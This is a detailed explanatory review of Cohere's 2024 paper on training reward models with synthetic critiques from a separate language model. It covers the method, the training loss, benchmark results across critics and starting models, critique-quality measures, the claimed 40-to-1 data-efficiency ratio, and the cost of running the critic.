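# Training reward models with synthetic critiques (Ye et al., Cohere, 2024)

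## What is the method, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Training with synthetic critiques is a way to build a reward model, the component that scores a language model's responses during one common kind of training. A separate language model first writes a short critique of each response, and the reward model then scores the response and critique together. Zihuiwen Ye, a doctoral student at Oxford, developed the method with five Cohere researchers during an internship at Cohere, a company that builds language models. Ye and colleagues reported in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) that good critiques made reward models more accurate, mainly when human-labelled data was scarce. They posted the paper on 31 May 2024, revised it that October, and published the final version in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

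### Reward models and their weaknesses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) explains that RLHF is appealing because nobody has to write down an explicit rule for what counts as a good response. Instead, annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on many of these pairs until it can give any response a numerical score that predicts what annotators would prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more responses that score well. The reward model does the scoring in place of annotators, who could not keep up with the volume.

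The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

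To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which normally turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. The new layer is a linear layer that turns the same internal state into one number. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes the conventional arrangement, in which the network processes the prompt and one response in a single forward pass and outputs a score.

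Ye and colleagues had several complaints about this, starting with the cost. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for reward modelling, according to *Llama 2* (2023), its account of how it trained its chat models. Few other groups can pay for that. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues wrote that existing public datasets were small or narrow in topic because money, time and annotator knowledge were limited. The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another.

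Another complaint is that reward models rely on superficial features. A preference pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not why. If annotators preferred longer responses, a model can fit the labels by rewarding length, and earlier work had found a strong correlation between length and reward. This shortcut fails when responses look different from those in the training data. Finally, a score comes with no explanation, so a developer who sees 0.57 cannot tell whether it reflects a correct answer or a confident tone.

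### From response to critique to score

The method adds a step before scoring, in which a language model, the critic, receives a prompt and one response and writes a critique. The critic does not receive the other response in the pair or the annotator's verdict. If it received the verdict, its critique could reveal it, and the reward model would learn to rely on a hint that is unavailable for new responses.

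The prompt tells the critic to write one short, specific paragraph on the response's helpfulness (how closely it answers the request) and correctness (whether it is honest and factually right). Ye and colleagues adapted the prompt from UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 wrote 255,864 critiques. The UltraFeedback prompt tells GPT-4 to act as a teacher, suggest improvements, and finish with an overall score from 1 to 10. The Cohere prompt asks for neither suggestions nor a score, so the reward model gets a critique with no ready-made rating to copy. The two prompts share little wording, although Ye and colleagues call their changes minimal.

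Cui and colleagues had scores and critiques for the same responses but kept them apart. They trained a reward model on the scores, and a different model to write critiques. Ye and colleagues instead made the critique part of the reward model's input. They append it to the response, after a short piece of fixed text that explains what follows, and the linear layer produces one number for the whole. Below, a reward model of this kind is a critique-conditioned reward model, and one that gets only the prompt and the response is a plain reward model. (Later designs, such as the one by Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, have the reward model write the critiques itself.)

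In one example from the paper, a user asks for a card game suited to a birthday party. The preferred response recommends Cards Against Humanity, and the rejected one proposes a scavenger hunt and a limbo competition. The critique of the rejected response describes these activities as potentially fun but notes that the user asked for a card game. The critique of the preferred response describes the suggestion as helpful but notes that some of the game's material may offend. The reward model correctly scores the preferred response higher, at 0.57 against 0.23. Both critiques mix praise with complaint and neither names the better response, so the reward model still has to learn which complaint would matter more to annotators, and it can learn that only from the human labels.

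A critique-conditioned reward model takes a critique as part of its input, so the same critic that annotated the training data must also critique each new response at test time before the model can score it. A plain reward model doesn't need this extra step.

### Why a critique might help

Ye and colleagues hypothesize that critiques help a reward model in much the same way that chain-of-thought prompting helps a language model, by having the reasoning written out before the answer. A plain reward model has to do all its checking inside one forward pass. Given a long piece of code with a bug in it, the model must find the bug, judge how serious it is and turn that into a score, without writing out any intermediate steps. A critic can write a paragraph about the same code. If the paragraph names the bug, the reward model only has to learn that people mark down responses with bugs, and a few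 thousand preference pairs may well be enough to teach it that.

The authors also expected critiques to supply information missing from the labels, which are implicit and sometimes ambiguous. Critiques point to features relevant to the task, so they might make the reward model rely less on length and similar shortcuts.

Both ideas depend on the critic being right, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that critiques can contain errors and invented facts. The critic may also simply be a better judge than the reward model, and its critiques may pass on its opinion. Critiques only partly solve the problem of unexplained scores. A developer can read what the critic wrote, but the linear layer computes the score from the prompt, response and critique together, and nothing in the training forces the score to follow from the critique.

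### The training objective

For the plain reward model, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_+) - r_\theta(x, y_-) - m(r)\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y_-$ the rejected one.
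- $r_\theta$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without the margin, $\sigma$ of the score difference is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.
- $m(r)$ is the margin, a number that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The $r$ inside it is that rating and has nothing to do with the score $r_\theta$.

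The critique-conditioned reward model has the same loss, with a critique attached to each response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D') = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-,\,c)\sim D'}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_+ : c_+) - r_\theta(x, y_- : c_-) - m(r)\big)$$

Here $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses, $c$ denotes both critiques together, the colon means "followed by", and $D'$ is the dataset with critiques added. No term rewards agreement with the critique.

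The birthday scores differ by 0.57 − 0.23 = 0.34. With no margin, $\sigma(0.34)$ is about 0.58, so the model gives the preferred response a 58% chance of winning, and the loss is $-\ln 0.58$, or about 0.54. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.88 if they were swapped. With a margin of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the loss for the original scores rises to $-\ln \sigma(0.14)$, or about 0.63, so training pushes them further apart.

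Ye and colleagues state that a clearer preference gets a larger margin, but they do not give the values they used. The idea comes from *Llama 2*, where Meta tried two sets of margins for its four ratings, a smaller one of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and a larger one of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the smaller set, a "slightly better" pair has a margin of 1/3, which would cancel nearly all of the 0.34 in the example. The smaller margins raised average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only from 62.5% to 63.0%, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the term because the improvement diminished as the data grew. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on the strength of a preference has never become standard practice. The missing values matter little for judging critiques, since the plain and critique-conditioned models share the same margin term.

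### Training data and models

The main experiments use about 5,000 preference pairs from open-ended, multi-turn conversations, each seeded with a synthetic prompt. For each pair, an earlier model wrote both responses and one human annotator chose the better one, with no ties allowed. Annotators also rated how much better the winner was, marking 86.6% of the pairs "slightly better", 12.6% "better" and 0.8% (roughly 40 pairs) "significantly better".

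This dataset is hard to learn from. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 60.9% of the "slightly better" ones. Annotators also agree less with each other on close pairs, and with only one annotator per pair, there is no second label to help catch mistakes. If critiques can make up for thin and noisy labels, they could help a lot on a dataset like this one.

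The models went through the data only once, in 155 steps of 32 pairs each (4,960 pairs), because longer runs led to overfitting. Training updated every parameter of the starting model as well as the new linear layer.

Ye and colleagues compared six critics:

- Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat, from Meta
- Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from Mistral
- Command R (35 billion parameters) and Command R+ (103 billion), from Cohere
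- GPT-4 Turbo, from OpenAI

They also used three starting models. Llama 2 7B and Command 35B are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The third, Command R, is also one of the critics. Cohere made it by training Command 35B further, partly on preference data. They trained 21 reward models in total, including one plain reward model for each starting model.

The comparison is slightly less reliable for Llama 2 7B. Its results were sensitive to the training settings, and the authors tried three learning rates for the runs with critiques, using 195 separate pairs to choose among them. They do not make clear whether they did the same for the plain model. If they did not, tuning could explain some of the difference between the two.

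### The tests

Ye and colleagues tested every model on two public datasets. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories, and Lambert and colleagues built it around pairs where one response is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The second dataset, from *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), depends more on taste, because its annotators weighed clarity, conciseness and formality along with correctness. Three annotators labelled each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then discarded the pairs on which the annotators disagreed most, which cut the set from about 2,500 pairs to about 1,000. Ye and colleagues used 762 of these.

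| Test set | Pairs | What the pairs contrast |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 358 | Responses to open-ended requests, usually with a clear gap in quality |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and subtly altered instructions, where the worse response often looks appealing |
| RewardBench: Safety | 740 | Refusals against harmful answers, plus harmless requests with alarming words in them, where the better response helps |
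| RewardBench: Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against buggy code in six programming languages (984 pairs), and correct against faulty mathematics (447) |
| PandaLM | 762 | Responses to everyday instructions from language models of about 7 billion parameters |

Accuracy on either dataset is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so random scores would give 50%. Ye and colleagues calculate the overall RewardBench score by averaging its four categories with the benchmark's own weighting, which counts code and mathematics equally within Reasoning even though they have different numbers of examples. RewardBench was new in 2024 and has since become too easy for the field's needs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that models score about 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2.

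A reward model's accuracy matters because the model is used to train a language model. Ye and colleagues assumed that a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model and cited earlier work in support, but they did not train a language model with any of their reward models.

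## How much did critiques improve accuracy, and how much did their quality matter?

Critiques usually made reward models more accurate when training started from a base model. They mostly reduced accuracy when training started from Command R, which Cohere had already trained on preference data. The choice of critic also mattered a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave the highest RewardBench average for all three starting models, while critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat made the Llama 2 7B reward model less accurate than it was without critiques.

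The table gives accuracies in per cent for the plain reward models and for those using critiques from three of the six critics. Ye and colleagues plot the overall RewardBench scores but do not give the numbers, so the averages below are calculated from the four category scores. The four categories have equal weight, as Lambert and colleagues weight them in RewardBench.

| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average (recomputed) | PandaLM |
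|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | **49.7** | 25.1 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 | **47.0** | 39.8 |
| | Command R+ | 19.3 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 69.9 | **54.7** | 37.9 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | **58.0** | 42.1 |
| Command 35B | none | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | **56.5** | 36.7 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 26.8 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 73.9 | **57.3** | 43.8 |
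| | Command R+ | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 | **61.4** | 50.0 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | **68.0** | 50.7 |
| Command R | none | 38.5 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | **69.5** | 63.4 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 33.5 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | **61.2** | 53.0 |
| | Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 | **61.1** | 52.8 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | **70.4** | 51.3 |

Across all six critics, average accuracy rose in 12 of the 18 runs that used critiques. It rose in five of the six runs that started from Llama 2 7B, all six from Command 35B and one of the six from Command R.

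The gains are smaller than Ye and colleagues state in the paper's text. They write that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the RewardBench score by 0.16 for the reward model trained from Llama 2 7B and by 0.14 for the one trained from Command 35B. Averaging their category scores equally gives gains of 0.083 and 0.115, while weighting the categories by number of examples gives about 0.12 for both. No weighting could produce 0.14 for Command 35B, because its largest gain in any category is 0.135. The stated gains from Command R+'s critiques, 0.1 and 0.062, are also higher than the equal-weight figures of 0.050 and 0.049. GPT-4 Turbo still ranks above Command R+ as a critic, but its stated gain for the Llama model is roughly twice the equal-weight figure.

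The paper reports one accuracy for each combination, without error bars. With Chat Hard's 456 pairs, the choice of test examples alone produces a standard error of about two points, and variation between training runs would add more. The 0.9-point rise that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques brought to Command R could therefore easily be chance, but the 11.5-point rise from Command 35B is too large to be explained that way.

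All of these scores were modest even for 2024. The best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard that October averaged about 94%.

### Where critiques helped

The largest and most consistent gains were in Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics. Without critiques, the Llama 2 7B reward model got 54.5% of these pairs right, little better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy to 75.0%. For the reward model built on Command 35B, critiques from all six models improved Reasoning accuracy, though Mixtral's did so by less than 0.1 percentage points. This fits the idea that critiques provide checks that a small model cannot do in one forward pass.

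Critiques also improved Chat Hard accuracy, but only those from the two strongest critics did so for every starting model. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added 5.7 to 10.3 points and Command R+'s added 2.2 to 5.3. Critiques from three of the other critics (Command R, Mixtral and Llama 2 70B Chat) slightly lowered accuracy when the starting model was Command 35B. A weak critic may well be misled by the same attractive wrong answers included in this category to mislead judges.

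Critiques hardly changed accuracy on Safety for the reward models built on base models, and that accuracy was poor. According to Lambert and colleagues' breakdown, the better response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, so a model that always preferred the refusal would score 66.2%. Without critiques, both base models scored 60.0%. Of the 14 reward models built on a base model, only the one from Command 35B with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored above 66.2%.

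### Why Command R got worse

When the reward model was trained from Command R, every critic's critiques lowered accuracy on Chat, Safety, Reasoning and PandaLM. Safety accuracy fell from 75.1% to between 63% and 65% with five of the critics, and to 74.1% with GPT-4 Turbo. PandaLM accuracy fell from 63.4% to between 51% and 55%, and was lowest with GPT-4 Turbo. Its critiques raised the average slightly, but only because accuracy rose on Chat Hard.

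Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had already learned to model preferences from a large amount of preference data, whereas base models had more room to benefit from critiques. That would explain a lack of improvement but not the losses. A reward model can in principle learn to ignore an unhelpful critique, but this one had only 155 training steps to do so, on inputs that may have looked unlike those in Command R's earlier training.

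Critique quality cannot be the whole cause either. With the same Command R+ critiques, the reward model built on Command 35B reached 81.4% on Reasoning, while the one built on Command R reached only 72.8%. Without critiques, Command R was ahead by more than 18 points. An unsuitable training setting may be part of the cause, since the paper reports tuning the learning rate only for Llama 2 7B.

The critique prompt may partly explain the poor Safety results. It does not mention harm, and it defines a response as helpful if it closely answers the request. A critic that applies this definition literally will find fault with a refusal, even when refusing is right.

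These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion of its limitations, where Ye and colleagues write that critiques add less when preference data is abundant but do not reduce final performance. That claim is about a separate experiment with far more than 5,000 pairs. But they then describe starting from a strong preference-tuned model as a similar case, with "limited improvement". In that case, five of the six critics lowered the RewardBench average by 3.7 to 8.4 points.

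Switching from Command 35B to Command R also improved average accuracy more than adding critiques to Command 35B did. Command R without critiques averaged 69.5%, higher than any critique-conditioned model built on a base model, including the one with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques (68.0%).

### Chat scores below chance

All but one of the 21 reward models scored between 19% and 39% on Chat, which should be the easiest category. One of its subsets pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker early model, and another pairs responses rated 10 out of 10 with responses rated 1.

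On 358 pairs, random scoring would rarely give a result more than five points from 50%. A score of 20% therefore means the model has learned something that reliably favors the worse response. Reversing every verdict of the plain Llama 2 7B model would raise its Chat score to 80%. Scores this low are also very unusual. In the full results of Lambert and colleagues, only two models fell below 50% on Chat, both small Qwen1.5 chat models, at 38.8% and 35.5%. Sixteen of the Cohere reward models scored lower than both.

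Ye and colleagues note that Chat accuracy is often below chance with 5,000 pairs and rises steeply with more data, but they do not explain why it starts so low. One explanation that fits the numbers is a bias against polished or elaborate responses. This bias would produce wrong answers in Chat, where the better response is usually more polished, but would help in Chat Hard, where the worse response often looks more attractive.

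The two Qwen models fit this pattern, with about 63% on Chat Hard. So does the plain Llama 2 7B model, which scored 64.3% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B scored only 57.2% there, though it is a far stronger reward model overall (96.9% on Chat and 88.5% on Reasoning). The Llama model is unlikely to have understood trick questions better. Apart from Starling, the only reward model above 50% on Chat was Llama 2 7B with critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat, and it fell below 50% in the other three categories, as if the bias had flipped. Ye et al. do not report testing this, and other superficial features could produce the same pattern.

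If the explanation is right, part of the Chat Hard accuracy in these experiments comes from a bias that happens to help on that category. The gains from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques are less likely to come from this bias, because Chat and Chat Hard accuracy both rose on both base models, whereas a stronger bias would have moved them in opposite directions. With Chat excluded from the average, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still improve accuracy by 9.6 points for Llama 2 7B, 10.9 for Command 35B and 1.4 for Command R, so the main result does not depend on Chat.

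The gains on PandaLM call for the same caution. Critiques from every critic raised accuracy for both base models, by as much as 17 points, but without critiques those models scored 25.1% and 36.7%. The best score with critiques was 50.7%, no better than random guessing.

### Measuring the quality of critiques

To find out whether better critiques led to better reward models, Ye and colleagues needed a separate measure of quality. They used MetaCritique, a scoring method that Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Critique of Critique*. It works in three steps:

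1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the prompt and its own critique of the response, which serve as references.
2. GPT-4 splits both critiques, the one under test and the reference, into the smallest statements that make sense alone.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each statement in the tested critique is factual, and whether the tested critique covers each statement in the reference.

Precision is the share of the tested critique's statements that are factual. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that the tested critique covers. F1 combines them as

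$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a critique makes eight statements, six of them factual, and covers four of the seven statements in the reference. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.57 and its F1 0.65.

The next table sets the MetaCritique scores, in per cent, beside the change in the recomputed RewardBench average, in points. (The F1 values are lower than the formula gives for the printed precision and recall, probably because F1 is an average over individual critiques.)

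| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Change from Llama 2 7B | Change from Command 35B | Change from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 63.0 | 55.0 | 54.8 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −8.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 69.3 | 61.8 | 62.3 | +3.1 | +2.7 | −4.7 |
| Command R | 71.1 | 60.1 | 62.5 | +1.9 | +2.7 | −3.7 |
| Command R+ | 76.7 | 60.7 | 64.2 | +5.0 | +4.9 | −8.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 71.0 | 65.5 | 64.4 | +4.2 | +1.1 | −7.5 |
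| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | – | +8.3 | +11.5 | +0.9 |

When reward models were trained from the two base models, critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat, the critic with the lowest F1, helped least. The other four critics have F1 scores within about two points of one another, so most of the apparent relationship between F1 and usefulness depends on Llama 2 7B Chat. Mixtral has the highest F1, but its critiques helped less than Command R+'s with both base models, and less than those of Command R and Llama 2 70B Chat with Command 35B. Precision matches the gains somewhat better, since Command R+ has the highest precision and its critiques produced the largest gains with both base models, but five critics are too few to settle which measure matters more. When the reward model was trained from Command R, the relationship disappeared, and Command R+'s critiques reduced accuracy as much as Llama 2 7B Chat's.

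The bigger gap is that the paper's only measure of critique quality leaves out GPT-4 Turbo, the critic with by far the largest gains, presumably because its critiques would be compared with GPT-4's own. For the other critics, recall partly measures how closely their critiques resemble GPT-4's.

Sun and colleagues checked their method against people. GPT-4's verdicts on individual statements agreed with their annotators' labels 85 to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. But they left code generation out of their test data because finding the errors needs special tools, and code makes up more than two-thirds of the RewardBench Reasoning pairs. Human critiques also had a lower F1 than GPT-3.5's (64.0 against 68.7), despite higher precision, because people wrote only about three statements per critique while language models wrote about eight. A short critique gets low recall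 even when it makes the one point that matters.

### The paperclip example

Sun and colleagues warn that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, because two good critiques can make quite different suggestions. One of Ye and colleagues' examples illustrates the problem. A user asks for uses for a paperclip, and the response suggests keeping papers together, marking pages and making a zipper pull, among other uses. All six critics assessed this response, which the annotator had preferred.

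Four of the critics, including GPT-4 Turbo, criticised the response as unimaginative. Mixtral's critique was that it lacked detail, such as how to mark a page with a paperclip. Command R+ found no fault and called the ideas creative. Only GPT-4 Turbo named uses that the response had missed, including pressing a device's pinhole reset button and ejecting a phone's SIM card. If the reference critique named those uses, a critic that proposed different but equally good ones would have lower recall.

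The two Cohere critics also mistakenly judged the response as though it were supposed to be a critique, when the prompt had told them to write an insightful critique of it. Command R concluded that the list of paperclip uses was not an insightful critique. A reward model trained on such text has to learn to disregard some of it.

### Independent evidence on the critics

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark, supplies the missing score for GPT-4 Turbo. It tested language models as critics on nine tasks, from translation to coding. GPT-4 marked each critique out of 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that counted as an 8. GPT-4 Turbo had drafted these references and human experts had revised them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 7.84, Mixtral 5.31, Llama 2 70B Chat 4.12 and Llama 2 7B Chat 3.44.

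This setup may favour GPT-4 Turbo, but another test put the four critics in the same order. Lan and colleagues had each critic give responses numerical scores, whose rank correlation with human scores was 0.64 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.51 for Mixtral, 0.33 for Llama 2 70B Chat and 0.21 for Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 Turbo also led in the Cohere experiments, which supports the claim that critique quality matters, at least between the best critic and the rest.

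The results for Llama 2 70B Chat are harder to reconcile. Lan and colleagues had two models revise flawed responses using critiques from different sources, and those from Llama 2 70B Chat were the least useful. On mathematics and code, InternLM2-20B-Chat produced a correct revision 7% of the time with those critiques, 10% with its own and 50% with human-revised reference critiques. Yet in the Cohere experiments, critiques from Llama 2 70B Chat raised Reasoning accuracy by 12 points for the reward model trained from Llama 2 7B and by 7 points for the one trained from Command 35B.

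The two results are compatible if critiques can be less precise for scoring than for repair. A model needs to know where the bug is to fix a program, but a reward model can rank two programs using even vague critiques, as long as those of the buggy program are slightly less favourable on average.

Human critiques may improve accuracy more than GPT-4 Turbo's. Ye and colleagues mention that early in the project they trained on a small number of human critiques and got slightly higher test accuracy. They do not report the accuracies, the number of critiques or the starting model. They also do not explain who wrote the critiques of the test responses, which the reward model would have needed too. If the result holds, it is another reason to doubt that F1 shows how useful critiques are, since human critiques have a lower F1 than GPT-3.5's.

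## How much human data can critiques replace, and how much of the gain is the critic's own judgement?

A reward model trained on 5,000 preference pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that one pair with high-quality critiques can be worth 40 ordinary pairs. The ratio applies to one dataset at one size, and it leaves out the cost of running the critic. When asked directly which response was better, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than any of the reward models that used its critiques.

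### The scaling experiment

Ye and colleagues trained reward models with and without critiques from Command R+ on each of four training sets, which had 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs. They call the starting model the "35B Command R base model". This almost certainly means Command 35B, because Command R+'s critiques made the reward model built on Command R less accurate.

Accuracy generally rose with more data, both with and without critiques. Critiques helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and at around 200,000 pairs the two kinds of model had similar scores. Command R+'s critiques therefore let the reward model reach a given accuracy with less data, but did not clearly raise the highest accuracy it could reach. With enough labelled examples, a plain reward model may learn most of what the critiques would have provided.

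The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is thinner. Ye and colleagues trained with its critiques only at 5,000 pairs and drew the result as a horizontal line across the chart, which stays above the plain model's curve all the way to 200,000 pairs. Their October 2024 revision describes this as a performance gap that persists with abundant data, which could suggest that all 200,000 pairs had GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The published version rewords the passage to make clear that only 5,000 did. This experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's critiques would still help a developer who already has 200,000 pairs.

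### Where the 40 comes from

The paper does not show the calculation behind the claim, but the GPT-4 Turbo result gives the same number, since 200,000 / 5,000 = 40. The plain model never caught up, so 40 is a minimum on this reading. The same division gives much lower ratios for the other critics on the chart.

| Critic | Plain pairs needed to match 5,000 pairs with critiques | Plain pairs per enriched pair | Plain pairs per critique |
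|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 | more than 20 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Command R | about 62,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | about 62,000 | 12 | 6 |

The chart leaves out Mixtral and Llama 2 7B Chat, whose critiques helped Command 35B least, so their ratios would presumably be lower still.

The last column matters because the paper's introduction equates 40 pairs with a single critique, while its conclusion equates them with a critique-enriched pair. Only the conclusion matches the experiment, since every enriched pair contains two critiques. Each enriched pair also contains a human label, so with critiques, developers need fewer labels but still need some.

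The ratio also shrinks as the dataset grows. For Command R+, it falls from 18 at 5,000 pairs to about 1 at 200,000, where the curves meet. The ratio of 18 is therefore a poor guide to how much data critiques would replace for a developer with 100,000 pairs.

### How far to trust the ratio

The figures of 62,000 and 90,000 are interpolated between measurements at 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, and small changes in accuracy shift them a lot. The average for Command R+'s critiques is only about 2 points higher than for Command R's, but the matching number of plain pairs is 28,000 higher, or roughly 13,000 pairs per point. The choice of test examples alone gives the RewardBench average a standard error of about one point, enough to move the Command R+ ratio from 18 to somewhere between 15 and 21. Any variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

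It is also unclear how Ye and colleagues trained the models that used more data. They write that all their reward models trained for 155 steps, which is enough to cover 5,000 pairs, but one pass through 200,000 pairs at the same batch size would take 6,250 steps. If they kept the other settings chosen for the small dataset, the plain model may have gained less from the extra data than it could have.

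A bigger problem is that the benchmark average combines categories that moved in opposite directions. Chat accuracy rose from below chance at 5,000 pairs to 91% at 10,000 (a size that appears only in the charts for individual categories). Chat Hard accuracy fell as the data grew, though it fell less with critiques.

Ye and colleagues do not say whether the plain model, the critique-conditioned model or both reached 91% in Chat. If the plain model did, the jump in Chat alone would raise its equal-weight average from 56.5% to about 73%, well above the 68.0% reached with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques at 5,000 pairs. To stay below 68.0%, the plain model would have to lose about 20 points in total across the other three categories. With categories weighted by their number of examples, Chat would add about 8 points, which is still two-thirds of what GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added at 5,000 pairs on that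 weighting. So much of the gain from the extra human data may have come from fixing the strange Chat scores, and 5,000 more pairs may have been enough for that. A comparison that started from 10,000 pairs could have given a very different ratio.

The kind of data matters too. A single annotator rated each "ordinary" pair in the main dataset, in most cases marking one response as only "slightly better", and adding more of these pairs seems to have brought limited gains. Starling-RM-34B, a plain reward model of almost the same size trained on other preference data, averages 82.7% across the four categories in Lambert and colleagues' results. The plain Cohere model stayed below 75% even with 200,000 pairs, however the categories are weighted. The starting models also differ, so the data cannot explain the whole gap, but 40 pairs from a better dataset might improve a reward model much more than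 40 of these.

These results measure benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues observe that progress in evaluating reward models has not been matched by progress in how well they work in later training. Critiques may therefore replace fewer human labels when the goal is a better language model than when it is a higher RewardBench score.

### The cost of running the critic

Human labels are collected once, but a critique-conditioned reward model needs a new critique for every response it scores. Most of that scoring happens during reinforcement learning.

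Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates and each update uses 256 prompts with four responses per prompt. These numbers are only illustrative. The critic then has to write

$$1{,}000 \times 256 \times 4 = 1{,}024{,}000$$

critiques, about 100 times the 10,000 needed for the reward model's training set. At 150 tokens (word fragments) per critique, this comes to about 154 million tokens of text. A plain reward model needs no generated text at all.

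The method may still save money. Using 5,000 pairs instead of 200,000 avoids 195,000 human labels. With one such run, the developer would need 1,034,000 critiques in total, so the method is cheaper if a critique costs less than about 19% as much as a human label. With five runs, the threshold falls to about 4%. Critiques from a language model may well cost less than that, but the threshold falls with every run, and developers often repeat runs.

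The delay is harder to avoid, because the critic generates its critique one token at a time and the reward model cannot score the response until the critique is finished. Command R+ is also about three times the size of the 35-billion-parameter reward model that uses its critiques. Because the reward model was trained on one critic's critiques, a developer who loses access to that critic would probably have to generate new critiques and retrain the reward model.

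Yu and colleagues, who call the method "SynRM" when comparing it with their own, object that methods that rely on a strong teacher model are costly and cannot improve the most capable models, for which no stronger teacher exists. The Cohere results only partly support the second objection. Command R's critiques helped the reward model built on Command 35B, which is the same size, but Llama 2 7B Chat's critiques made the one built on Llama 2 7B worse. A critic of equal size can therefore help a little, but only the strongest model in the experiment achieved a ratio like 40 to 1.

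### Does the reward model add anything to its critic?

If the reward model only learns to extract the critic's judgement from the critique, the method is an indirect form of knowledge distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's ability. The obvious check is to have the critic judge the responses directly and see whether the reward model is more accurate.

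Ye and colleagues did this with Command R+. They had it score each response on its own from 0 to 10, and counted a pair as correct if the preferred response scored higher. In a second version, Command R+ wrote a critique before scoring. The table compares both versions with other uses of Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent. The averages give the four categories equal weight. The two reward models with critiques started from Command 35B. The scores for comparing the two responses directly come from Lambert and colleagues.

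| System | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ scores each response | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 | **39.0** |
| Command R+ writes a critique, then scores | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 | **50.7** |
| Command R+ compares both responses | 95.1 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 70.4 | **69.7** |
| Reward model with Command R+ critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 | **61.4** |
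| GPT-4 Turbo compares both responses | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | **85.9** |
| Reward model with GPT-4 Turbo critiques | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | **68.0** |

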